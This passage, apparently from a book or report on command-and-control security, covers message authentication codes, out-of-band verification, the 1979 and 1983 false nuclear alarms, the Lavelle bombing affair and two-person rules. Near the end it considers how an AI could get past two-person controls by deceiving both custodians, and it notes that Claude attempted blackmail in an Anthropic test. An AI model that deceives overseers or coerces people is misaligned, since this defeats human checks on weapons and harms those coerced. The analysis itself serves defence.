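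However, the scheme has a serious flaw. An enemy who intercepts a genuine order can add or subtract 337. The remainder stays the same, but an odd number becomes even or an even one becomes odd, so the missiles go to the other country. A good code has to resist both impersonation, which is inventing a message from nothing, and substitution, which is changing a genuine one.

A standard remedy makes the tag depend on the whole message. Choose a prime number *p*, give each possible order a number *m* smaller than *p*, and let the key be two random numbers *a* and *b*, also smaller than *p*. The tag is

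*t* = (*a* × *m* + *b*) mod *p*,

which is the remainder after dividing *a* × *m* + *b* by *p*. With *p* = 101, *a* = 7 and *b* = 30, order 2 gets the tag 44. An enemy who intercepts it learns that 2*a* + *b* leaves a remainder of 44. But 101 different keys fit that fact, one for each value of *a*, and each gives order 3 a different tag. He is left with a guess that succeeds once in 101 times.

The sender must use each key only once. If he reused the same key to send order 3 with its correct tag, 51, the enemy could subtract one equation from the other, find *a* = 7 and forge any order.

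A forger who guesses a random tag of *n* bits succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For 20 bits that is 1 in 1,048,576, about the same as guessing a six-digit PIN on the first try. A thousand different guesses would raise the chance to about one in a thousand, so the receiver needs to limit attempts. Each extra bit halves the forger's chance, so designers can make it as small as they like.

These figures hold only if people keep the key secret, because a code that everyone knows gives no protection. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. Others say that only a separate use-control code was set to zeros.

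An AI without the keys is in the same position as any other forger. Even if it imitated the president's voice perfectly, the command centre would still ask for the code on his card. But if the president himself orders a launch because of a false report, the command centre adds the correct tag and the crew always accepts the order, whether the tag is 20 bits long or 200.

### Confirming an order by another route

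Out-of-band verification means confirming a message through a channel separate from the one that carried it. Bank customers do this when they receive a worrying text message and ring the number printed on their card instead of the number in the text. For a military order, the method has four conditions:

1. The channel is separate, so that an enemy who controls the data link does not also control the confirmation.
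2. The equipment is separate, because a telephone call that runs through the same faulty server is open to the same fault.
3. The receiver starts the contact, with a number or address already on file. Otherwise a forger can send a false confirmation along with the false order.
4. The confirmation draws on a separate source of facts, meaning something other than the information that led to the order.

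Suppose an enemy forges an order to strike the vehicle in the valley, and an officer at the drone's control station in the hypothetical squadron receives it. She calls the squadron commander on a number from her own directory, and he tells her that he gave no such order. The first three conditions are enough to catch this forgery.

Suppose the order was real but somebody changed the coordinates on the way. If the officer asks the commander only whether he ordered a strike, he will say yes and the wrong coordinates will stand. To catch the change, the officer has to read the coordinates back to the commander, and he has to compare them with a record that the software carrying the order could not have altered.

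Suppose the targeting tool has labelled a bus as a rocket launcher. The commander confirms every digit because he gave the order and wants it carried out. The line is secure, but the call makes the officer more confident in a mistake. Only the fourth condition helps here. Somebody has to look at the vehicle through a camera that does not feed the targeting tool, or ask a person in the valley.

A submarine crew has little way to check the facts behind a launch order. The 1997 system gives the crew two secrets that arrived on board by different paths, but a single message completes both checks. The procedure includes no call back to the command centre or second source of facts, because the Navy required that the new system not delay a launch or lengthen the message, and because a submarine that transmits can give away its position. Any check on the facts therefore has to happen before the order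 goes out, either at the command centre or in the warning system.

### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him, holding that a launch officer did not need to know the answer.

Hering accepted that the codes could show that the order came from the president. He wanted to know whether anyone had checked the judgement behind it, and he could not learn that from anything in the crew's safe. The system leaves little room for such doubts at his level. Only two of the five missile crews in a squadron need to vote for a launch, so the missiles would launch even if the other three refused.

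James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, soon shared this worry. Richard Nixon was drinking heavily before he resigned as president in 1974, according to *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Schlesinger reportedly told the joint chiefs to pass any emergency order from the president through him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Schlesinger had no legal authority to do this, and nobody knows what would have happened if an order had come.

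Former officials give a more reassuring answer. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if the president had called for a nuclear strike without any crisis, he would have asked what was going on, whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake, rather than saying "no". Officers also have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order. These questions are about whether an order is sound, and the people who ask them are much better informed than a missile crew.

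Two things weaken this answer. The questions depend on which officers are on duty, since the president does not need anyone's consent, and they take time. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, distinguishes between cases where the president wakes up the military and cases where the military wakes up the president. Kehler's questions suit the first case, but in the second, an attack seems to be on its way and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

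The Union of Concerned Scientists proposes making the informal check a rule. The Pentagon's command centre would send a president's launch order only if two other high-level officials agreed, preferably those next in the line of succession. Either could veto an order that was illegal or unwise, or that came from a president who seemed unfit. If the country had already suffered a nuclear attack and the two officials could not both be reached quickly, the president could decide with one other official, or alone if necessary.

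This comes closer to answering Hering's question than any code could. It would help most when the president's judgement is the problem. If the warning system is at fault, all three people would probably see the same false report of an attack.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. The Air Force sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado. Officers there contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. None had detected a launch, and within minutes the staff concluded that the alarm was false.

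The command centres were far apart and different people ran them, but their screens showed data from the same computers, so agreement among them was not independent confirmation. The officers resolved the doubt by bypassing the computers and checking the sensors directly, which meets the fourth condition for out-of-band verification.

In September 1983, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, decided that the alarm was probably false, because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but he could have told his superiors that the attack was real. *Nuclear Command and Control* states that satellites later confirmed his judgement, while other accounts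 give more weight to ground radar, which detected nothing.

Petrov rightly gets a lot of credit, but his reasoning would have failed in Colorado in 1979, because the exercise data showed the massive strike that a Soviet or American officer would expect at the start of a nuclear war. A sensible person has no reason to doubt a false picture that looks plausible, so only independent evidence can help.

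Neither alarm led to a launch order, so nobody had an order to authenticate. If either government had decided to retaliate, its order would have been genuine, and in the American case the codes would have matched.

The United States now builds the comparison into its warning system. Knight-Boyle describes a process combining two independent sources based on different physical principles, such as satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile in flight. But the radars may not pick up a long-range missile until about ten minutes after launch, and the president has roughly that long to decide. He could order a launch on the satellite warning alone. The radars would then confirm or refute the warning after the American missiles had left, and nobody can recall them.

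### Promises of human control

Nuclear-armed states have made several promises to keep people in charge, and their wording matters because a person can control a decision but base it on false information. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, observes that the text does not mention AI. It is still the broadest of these promises because "informing" could cover warning systems and intelligence.

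*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks, 2024) reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who gives the order himself after an AI has misled him would meet that standard.

On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demands human control and oversight of the systems that carry warnings and orders for nuclear forces, including those that contain AI. The United Nations reported that in the committee vote 118 countries supported the text, 44 abstained and nine opposed it, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear weapons state voted in favour.

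Britain, France and the United States thus voted against a demand that sounds much like their own 2022 promise. One explanation is that they object to other countries regulating their arsenals, whatever the rule. The American objection to a companion resolution on military AI fits this explanation. The delegation warned of a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

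Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject twice in late 2026. After their September meeting in Washington, the Chinese summary said that AI must stay under human control, while the American summary announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures lack any means of enforcement or verification, so they are not arms control.

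Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

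TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The two governments would also have to settle which operations count as major and how much a human must do to be "involved". Under a loose reading, a person who presses a button when the software recommends it would count as involved.

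In Shenzhen, Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date. Putin added that nobody would be forced to comply.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes more precise proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and China cannot use the phrase for very different amounts of machine autonomy.

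### AI in warning and planning

People disagree about using AI in the work that comes before a launch decision, but hardly anyone argues publicly for letting an AI launch nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

There is a good case for some of this. Software that detects a launch sooner could give a president extra minutes, and software that recognises exercise data could prevent a false alarm like the one in 1979. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, accepts that AI could make warning more consistent and weapons safer. But he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortens decision time or reduces the human role in a launch.

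In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that China and the United States both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. Both statements can be true because "nuclear-related" is a broad category. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them.

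Shanahan worries most about these neighbouring systems. An image model in Maven might misidentify some vehicles, and a language model might then summarise the result for an analyst writing about an adversary's preparations for war. The assessment may reach the president with no sign that either model was used, and this would not break any promise about the launch decision itself. Advisers who tend to trust machines under pressure would be less likely to look for such a sign.

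AI could also remove the protection that helped in 1979. If software merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an error in the merging affects everything the officers see. They can still catch it if they have the raw data from each sensor, the training to read it and permission to take the time to check. A more accurate system could make this ability harder to maintain, since officers who never find an error have little reason to keep practising.

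War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at civil nuclear power plants, and show that each combination of AI and other components stays below it. This has the advantage of measuring the outcome, so a human in the loop would count only as far as having one reduces the danger.

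But someone has to calculate the chance of accidental war, and Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the entire nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. Power-plant regulators can draw on long records of failed pumps and valves, whereas false nuclear alarms are few and governments keep many of the details secret. An estimate might still help compare two designs, such as one that keeps the raw radar feed and one that removes it, but it would be much less convincing as evidence that the chance was below one in a million.

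At a minimum, Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would at least tell a president when to ask where a claim came from. To get a useful answer, the president would also need someone who had checked the claim against other evidence, and enough time to listen.

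## The Lavelle affair: disputed bombing orders sent through genuine channels

The Lavelle affair can show what people do when an order is genuine but the commander may have had no right to give it. The false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1983 can't, because they never led to a launch order. Between November 1971 and March 1972, aircrews bombed targets in North Vietnam on orders that came through normal channels from General John Lavelle, who commanded the US Air Force's units in Vietnam and Thailand. The Air Force later counted 28 of these missions as unauthorised, and some of the official reports described enemy fire that the crews had not seen. Lavelle lost his command and two of his four stars. People who have studied the case still disagree about whether he broke the rules or did what the president wanted.

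### The protective reaction rule

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968 to encourage peace talks but kept flying reconnaissance aircraft over the country. Within a month the North Vietnamese shot one down. The Air Force then sent fighters as escorts and allowed them "protective reaction", which meant hitting back at a site that attacked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle* (2006) quotes the rule as the Joint Chiefs of Staff restated it in 1970. In the southern part of North Vietnam, fighters could strike a missile or anti-aircraft gun site that fired at American aircraft or "was activated against" them, but they had to respond immediately and could not return later to retaliate.

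"Activated" referred to the fire-control radar that a missile crew had to use to track an aircraft before firing. A receiver in the American cockpit sounded a tone when it picked up the radar's beam. The pilot then had several seconds to attack the site or get out of the way.

In late 1971 the North Vietnamese linked these radars to continuously running long-range search radars. The search radars supplied the aircraft's position, so a missile crew could leave its own radar off until launch. The cockpit receiver could not detect the search radars, so pilots got little or no warning. Clodfelter (2026), in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, attributes the loss of two American fighters in December to this tactic.

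The rule had made each attack depend on what the enemy did, but Lavelle concluded that the defences were now "activated against" every aircraft over North Vietnam. If so, every mission met the rule's condition, and his staff could plan a strike in advance and send crews to carry it out whether or not anybody fired.

Lavelle said his superiors had encouraged him. By his account, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told him in late 1971 to interpret the rules liberally, not to ask Washington for a ruling, and to expect his support. The Los Angeles Times' *Fight to vindicate general dies in the Senate* (2010) reports that Laird confirmed in 2007 that he had authorised a liberal reading. Lavelle also heard second-hand that General John Vogt, speaking for the Joint Chiefs at a conference in Honolulu, had said field commanders were not aggressive enough. Vogt remembered saying that they could not fire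 first but could respond with as much force as they liked once the enemy had fired.

### A report form with no entry for radar

On 23 January 1972 intelligence suggested that North Vietnamese fighters were moving to Dong Hoi, an airfield near the border with South Vietnam, to attack an American bomber. Lavelle ordered a strike on the runway and followed it from his command post in Saigon. The strike succeeded, and a pilot radioed that there had been no enemy reaction. Lavelle objected that they could not report "no reaction".

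Lavelle later testified that he wanted crews to report hostile radar, but he did not explain this at the time. His operations chief, Major General Alton Slay, told Colonel Charles Gabriel to report enemy reaction after every such strike, whether or not there had been any. Gabriel commanded the wing at Udorn in Thailand, which flew 25 of the 28 disputed missions.

The wing recorded each mission on a standard form, the OPREP-4, which fed a computer database through punch cards. According to Clodfelter, the form listed four kinds of enemy reaction: missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and fighters. Analysts had to pick one, and radar was not an option, so they picked anti-aircraft guns and then had to make up supporting details. Even if Lavelle's instruction was honest, nobody could follow it on this form without making false entries.

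Two days later, a crew told Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at Udorn, that they had met no enemy fire but had instructions to report some. His supervisor told him to invent the details and "make it look real", and an officer confirmed the instruction. Franks wrote down 10 to 15 rounds of 23-millimetre fire. Some later reports also named a false target, such as a missile site when the crew had bombed a truck or a supply area.

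Meanwhile Gabriel's wing sent truthful accounts of the strikes to headquarters in separate, restricted messages. He guessed that the OPREP-4 went to some people who had no need to know. Cover stories were common in this war. For years the government had described its bombing of Laos as "armed reconnaissance", and the Air Force kept two sets of reports for the secret B-52 raids on Cambodia. The people who filed a false report could therefore see it as official secrecy.

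### Franks's letter and Lavelle's removal

Franks would normally have taken his complaint to the wing's inspector general. At Udorn that was Colonel Jerome O'Malley, who was also Gabriel's deputy and already knew about the reports. Franks instead wrote to Harold Hughes, a senator from his home state of Iowa who sat on the Armed Services Committee. White (2011), in *Trials of Command*, dates the letter to 25 February 1972. Hughes removed Franks's name from the letter and gave the letter to another senator, who sent it to the Secretary of the Air Force. It reached General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, on 8 March. The next day Ryan's inspector general, Lieutenant General Louis Wilson, was on his way to Saigon.

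Everyone talked to Wilson freely. Lavelle said he had never seen an OPREP-4, and the invented details astonished him. He asked three of his staff to reconcile the form with the missions he had been ordering. When they could not, he stopped the strikes, about two weeks after Franks wrote his letter.

Wilson counted 28 missions and 147 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). *Violating Reality* (Clodfelter, 2016) compares this with the 25,000 to 40,000 sorties that Lavelle's command flew in the same four months. The disputed flights made up at most six in a thousand, so a random check of the paperwork could easily have missed them. An auditor who did pick a falsified form would have read that the enemy had fired.

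Ryan recalled Lavelle and let him choose between retiring and staying on as a two-star general. Lavelle retired, and on 7 April the Pentagon announced that he had done so for "personal and health reasons". That explanation stood for about a month, until a congressman demanded an investigation. The House held a hearing in June, and the Senate held a longer series of hearings in September. In October the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 against a proposal to retire him with three stars, which left him with two.

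The affair also ended Franks's work in intelligence. In June a *New York Times* article disclosed that the informant was a sergeant at Udorn who had written to a senator from Iowa. Franks's section had two sergeants, and only he came from Iowa. Working there became difficult, so he asked for a transfer and became a clerk typist. He filed charges against Lavelle and 23 others, but the Secretary of the Air Force dismissed the charges within three weeks. Slay, Gabriel and O'Malley all became four-star generals, and Gabriel later led the Air Force.

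### Whether Lavelle exceeded his authority

Ryan told Congress that the missions were not reactions, because officers had briefed the crews before take-off to hit a target whatever the enemy did. He added that some targets were neither missile radars nor anti-aircraft guns. Lavelle conceded that some of his interpretations were "probably beyond the literal intention of the rules".

Lavelle had also received a warning. On 5 January, his aircraft bombed a radar at Moc Chau that guided enemy fighters. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, had approved the attack. The Joint Chiefs accepted its logic but told Abrams that it fell outside the rules and that he should not repeat it. The Dong Hoi strike came 18 days after the one at Moc Chau.

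Slay testified that Lavelle knew crews would report enemy reaction whether or not there was any, "because he directed it". Clodfelter distrusts Slay as a witness. Slay also told senators that Lavelle was away in the United States during the planning for Moc Chau, but recordings of Abrams's conversations show that Lavelle was present. Ryan considered the false reporting worse than the bombing, because Lavelle had put his subordinates in a position where they had to falsify records.

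Lavelle's defenders found their best evidence on Richard Nixon's White House tapes. *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (2007), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, introduced the recordings into the dispute. Aloysius Casey, a retired general, wrote it with his son Patrick, who also acted as a lawyer for Lavelle's family. On 3 February 1972 Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador in Saigon, asked Nixon to give Abrams more freedom to bomb surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites. Nixon replied that Abrams "can hit SAM sites, period". He wanted the military to keep calling the strikes protective reaction and to keep quiet about them until after his visit to China later that month. In June he told his adviser Henry Kissinger that Lavelle was getting "a bad rap". Two weeks later he told reporters that the bombing "wasn't authorized".

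The February recording covers only part of the dispute. Nixon spoke after the November strikes, Dong Hoi and the first false reports, and he mentioned missile sites, not trucks or supply areas. The 2007 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine concedes that no direct evidence shows whether Bunker passed the instruction on. It treats a message of 7 February from Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as confirmation, but the passage it quotes permits strikes only in the northern part of the demilitarised zone between the two Vietnams. On 21 March Moorer reminded Lavelle's command that crews could strike only when enemy defences fired or were activated against them. White interprets this as the withdrawal of a secret change to the rules, but the reminder would also make sense if no change had ever reached the field.

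Other records are more favourable to Lavelle. Moorer praised the Dong Hoi strike to Nixon as an example to follow. From early February, Lavelle sent truthful summaries through Abrams to Laird and on to the president. Clodfelter calculates that these covered 70% of the disputed strikes, and neither Lavelle nor Abrams received a complaint. Nixon himself had approved attacks on artillery on 16 and 17 February that were later listed as unauthorised.

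In 1973 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, J. Fred Buzhardt, explained to senators that nobody could prove a crime, because falsifying records requires an intent to deceive and the officers had reported the facts correctly to their superiors. He added that the January strike on Dong Hoi was the only mission for which investigators could show with any confidence that there had been no enemy fire. Aircrews can easily miss gunfire from the ground, but a crew that reports fire it did not see has filed a false report even if somebody was shooting.

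White, an Air Force officer who wrote his study at the Marine Corps staff college, thinks that Lavelle had authority for the strikes but that his careless instruction damaged honesty throughout his command and justified his removal. The claim about authority is harder to support than the rest. Lavelle's superiors clearly encouraged him, and by February the president wanted such strikes, but for the earlier ones the record contains mostly encouragement.

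### The dispute over his rank

An Air Force board examined the tapes in 2009 and decided that the service had treated Lavelle unjustly. In August 2010, 31 years after Lavelle's death, Barack Obama nominated him to regain his fourth star. The secretaries of defense and the Air Force had recommended it, according to Federal News Network's *Lavelle posthumously nominated to general* (2010).

That December the Senate committee declined to vote, and the nomination lapsed. The committee's leaders, Carl Levin and John McCain, wanted the Pentagon to examine "apparent inconsistencies" in newly released State Department records that the Air Force board had not seen. James Woolsey, its chief counsel in 1972, wrote that Lavelle had been authorised to order all the missions. Kissinger told the Los Angeles Times that Nixon never issued formal orders for the bombing and that Lavelle repeatedly violated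 the orders he did have.

William Webster, a former FBI director, then led a review of the case from 2011 to 2015. His committee judged that Lavelle had served honourably before he became a four-star general but would not say the same of his time in Vietnam. In late 2024 Congress adopted this view and gave him the three-star rank that the Senate had refused him in 1972. The family's representatives asked whether this was only honorary, and an official replied in an email released by the Department of Defense (2025) that the advancement was real and would change his official record.

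Clodfelter, a professor emeritus at the National War College, reopened the argument in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in September 2026. He wants Congress to restore Lavelle's fourth star. He argues that neither the 2010 committee nor Webster's examined essential documents that remained classified until late 2015. He also contends that Lavelle "acted as he was ordered", though the evidence doesn't show this for the strikes before February.

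### What crews and headquarters could know

Gabriel's crews could not settle this dispute from an airfield in Thailand. Their orders came from the right headquarters by the right route, so authentication would not have revealed a problem. If the Air Force was right, the orders were authentic but not authorised. The crews could not detect that, because the rules of engagement were scattered across many messages and directives, and the crews relied on Lavelle's headquarters to tell them what the rules allowed. Gabriel testified that he answered to that one authority for both the rules and the strikes.

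If Lavelle's defenders are right, he had authority for the strikes, but it was secret. Nixon had changed the rule in conversation and wanted no announcement, so neither a wing commander nor an inspector could look the change up. Wilson compared the strikes with the rules on file and found violations. A dated, signed record of the change could have protected Lavelle, but it would also have risked the publicity Nixon was trying to avoid.

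Headquarters had a similar problem with the reports. According to the Air Force, Washington relied on the command it was supervising for evidence of that command's compliance, and the OPREP-4s recorded the enemy fire that would make a strike lawful. According to the other account, senior leaders received the truth in separate messages, and the forms misled Congress, the public and anyone who later used the database. On either account, someone who read only the form could not have noticed anything wrong.

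*Newsweek* wrote that scores of people were caught up in the affair, including pilots, commanders and intelligence officers. Most of them had an innocent explanation available, because each could take his superior's confidence as a sign that someone higher had approved. Slay testified that he did not think Lavelle would be "such a damned fool" as to act on his own.

Franks broke this pattern by writing to someone who did not depend on Lavelle's command for promotion or information. He exposed either a general who had exceeded his orders, as the Air Force held, or a policy that the president was hiding and for which the general took the blame. His letter quickly ended the strikes, but it could not show who had authorised them, because Franks knew only what had happened at Udorn.

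### If one system writes both the order and the report

No public record describes an AI concealing a strike in this way, so any lesson for AI from the affair rests on analysis, not evidence. The comparison is also imperfect, because Lavelle's officers obeyed him for his command authority, and a planning tool has no rank. In the hypothetical squadron, the tool's plan takes effect only after the commander approves it with his own card.

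The tool could still take on part of Lavelle's role if it interpreted the rules for the people who approve strikes. For example, it might label each proposed target "within the rules of engagement". The commander would then get both the order and the standard for judging it from the same source, as Gabriel did. A military lawyer who read the rules and the evidence without seeing the tool's label would restore some independence.

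A larger difference is the number of people who know. Suppose 100 people know a report is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With five people, it falls to about 10%. These figures are invented, and real colleagues don't act independently, since the same fear or innocent explanation can keep them all quiet. But if software fills in the forms, there may be nobody who knows the report is false.

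Suppose the squadron's targeting tool also writes the strike report. It marks a bus as a rocket launcher, and the order lists the target as a launcher. After the strike, the tool examines the drone's video, makes the same mistake and reports one launcher destroyed. The order and the report agree, so a supervisor who compares them finds nothing to question, even if the tool isn't hiding anything. Franks became suspicious because he had to write something different from what a crew had told him, but nobody in this squadron has to write down something they know to be untrue.

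A language model filling in the form used at Udorn would also have to choose among four kinds of enemy fire, and might supply a plausible answer when the true one was "none". A fifth option for "none or unknown" would help, provided the software did not reject reports that used it. Otherwise the form would still encourage false answers, as it did for the analysts in 1972.

Software can also be easier to audit than Lavelle's headquarters was, because a computer can save every draft, every change and the complete video of a strike. Wilson had to reconstruct events from forms and interviews. The squadron could keep these records on equipment that the targeting tool cannot alter, and have an analyst from another unit write the report from the unlabelled video. An auditor could then compare the report with the saved records.

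The analyst would also need someone to report a discrepancy to. An inspector who serves as the squadron commander's deputy would repeat the arrangement at Udorn, so the inspector should answer to someone other than the commander and be able to open the raw recordings. Without such an inspector, the squadron might first hear about the bus from people in the valley, and its own records would contradict their account.

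## Two-person rules and separation of duties

Militaries divide work in several ways to protect weapons and keys. For example, an analyst from another unit might write the strike report, which the targeting tool could otherwise write alone. An AI could get around some of these methods without touching a key, but others would block it completely.

### Dividing a task and dividing a secret

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or component can complete it. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of payroll, where whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. The two employees do different jobs, and neither job is enough to steal the money.

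A two-person rule requires two authorised people for an action, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, apart from specific exceptions. Both must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step, so a guard who watches a technician service a warhead but could not recognise a wrong step does not count as the second person.

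Two-person integrity applies the same rule to cryptographic keys. *Two-Person Integrity*, a guide to handling key material, explains that two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys. The keys are kept in a safe with two combination locks, and nobody may hold both combinations.

Split knowledge divides a secret, such as a key, so that each custodian has only a part and cannot learn the whole from it. Under two-person integrity, the whole key is kept in a safe, and either custodian can read it once both have opened the safe.

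The hypothetical drone squadron has separation of duties but not a two-person rule, because the commander may be unable to tell that the intelligence officer has misidentified the vehicle. Somebody who wants the drone to hit a bus therefore only has to fool the officer. A two-person rule would require both the officer and the commander to examine the video and know how to interpret it.

### Missile crews and key custodians

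In an American missile silo, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Two officers who conspired would still lack the unlock codes that arrive with the launch order. Crawford, in *nuclear safety*, a newsletter article on weapon locks, writes that the Air Force relaxed its strict two-person policy for crews once the missiles' coded locks were in use. If so, it treated codes held elsewhere as a partial substitute for a second person in the room.

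Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units marked out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components. A violation occurred as soon as a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if he touched nothing. Team members could lose sight of each other briefly when a task made this unavoidable. Anyone who saw a wrong step had to act at once to stop it and then report it. The Air Force has since moved the subject into a broader instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020).

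Some rules limited who could form a team. The person controlling the entrance to a no-lone zone could not team up with someone inside it, because a corrupt gatekeeper could then admit an accomplice and serve as the accomplice's second person. Two people who both had only interim certification could not form a team either. The people who stored tamper-evident seals could not also install them, since an installer with a private supply could break a seal and replace it.

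The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) similarly separates knowledge from access. Officials cleared to study how a weapon might be detonated without authorisation, including ways to bypass its safeguards, are barred from joining a two-person team that could give them access to a weapon. They may be completely trustworthy, but a partner could find it much harder to catch someone who knew how to bypass the safeguards.

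### What a second person costs an insider

Under a two-person rule, a corrupt custodian must deceive, coerce or recruit his partner, and each attempt may expose him. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 5% of his colleagues would agree to help, 25% would report him, and the rest would refuse and keep quiet. If he keeps asking until somebody agrees or reports him, his chance of success is 5 / (5 + 25), or one in six. This example shows why the reporting rate matters as much as the honesty of any one partner.

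Rotating the pairs makes collusion even harder. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces government guidance to consider rotation. If our custodian has one accomplice among 20 colleagues and a computer pairs people at random, he works with the accomplice on about one shift in 20. He can wait for that shift, so rotation mostly delays a patient spy, but it helps much more against a conspiracy that needs access on a particular day.

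The rule is also burdensome in ordinary times. On Schneier's security blog (2005), a reader who said he had handled cryptographic material called two-person control a "scheduling nightmare". His unit split its staff between those who knew the safe's outer combination and those who knew the inner one, and it needed someone from each group available at all times. The NIST guidance also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response.

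An AI would face different obstacles from a foreign power. It would not need a willing traitor if it could deceive both people, and the same false information may be enough to deceive them both. Coercion is also possible, since Claude attempted blackmail in Anthropic's test, but a frightened witness could report the threat, while two deceived people would think they had done their jobs properly and see nothing to report.

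### A secret that needs two of three people

Split knowledge works badly if the squadron simply cuts a six-digit code into halves, because each holder then knows three digits and has only 1,000 possibilities to try instead of a million. The secret-sharing scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 avoids this leak.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer, meaning the person or machine that creates the shares, picks a random slope, here 3, and writes down the line

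*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* modulo 11.

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The secret is the value at *x* = 0. The dealer gives one share to each of three people:

- At *x* = 1, the value is 10.
- At *x* = 2, it is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- At *x* = 3, it is 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

Suppose the holders of the shares at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 meet. Their values are 10 and 2, so the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. They step back from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 and get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The holders at 2 and 3 find the slope 5 − 2 = 3 and step back twice to get 2 − 6 = −4, which also equals 7 modulo 11. The holders at 1 and 3 find a difference of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they get the slope 3 and the same secret.

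One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. For the person with the value 10 at *x* = 1, every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits. A secret of 4 would need a slope of 6, and a secret of 0 would need a slope of 10. The dealer was equally likely to pick any slope from 0 to 10, so the holder can guess the secret no better than a stranger could. With a modulus of 11, a guess has a 1 in 11 chance of being right, so real systems use very large primes.

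Requiring two of three people instead of two of two makes the key easier to obtain when it is needed, but also easier to misuse. Suppose each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others. The squadron lacks the key 19% of the time with two holders, but only 2.8% of the time with three. However, a corrupt holder now has two possible partners instead of one. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000.

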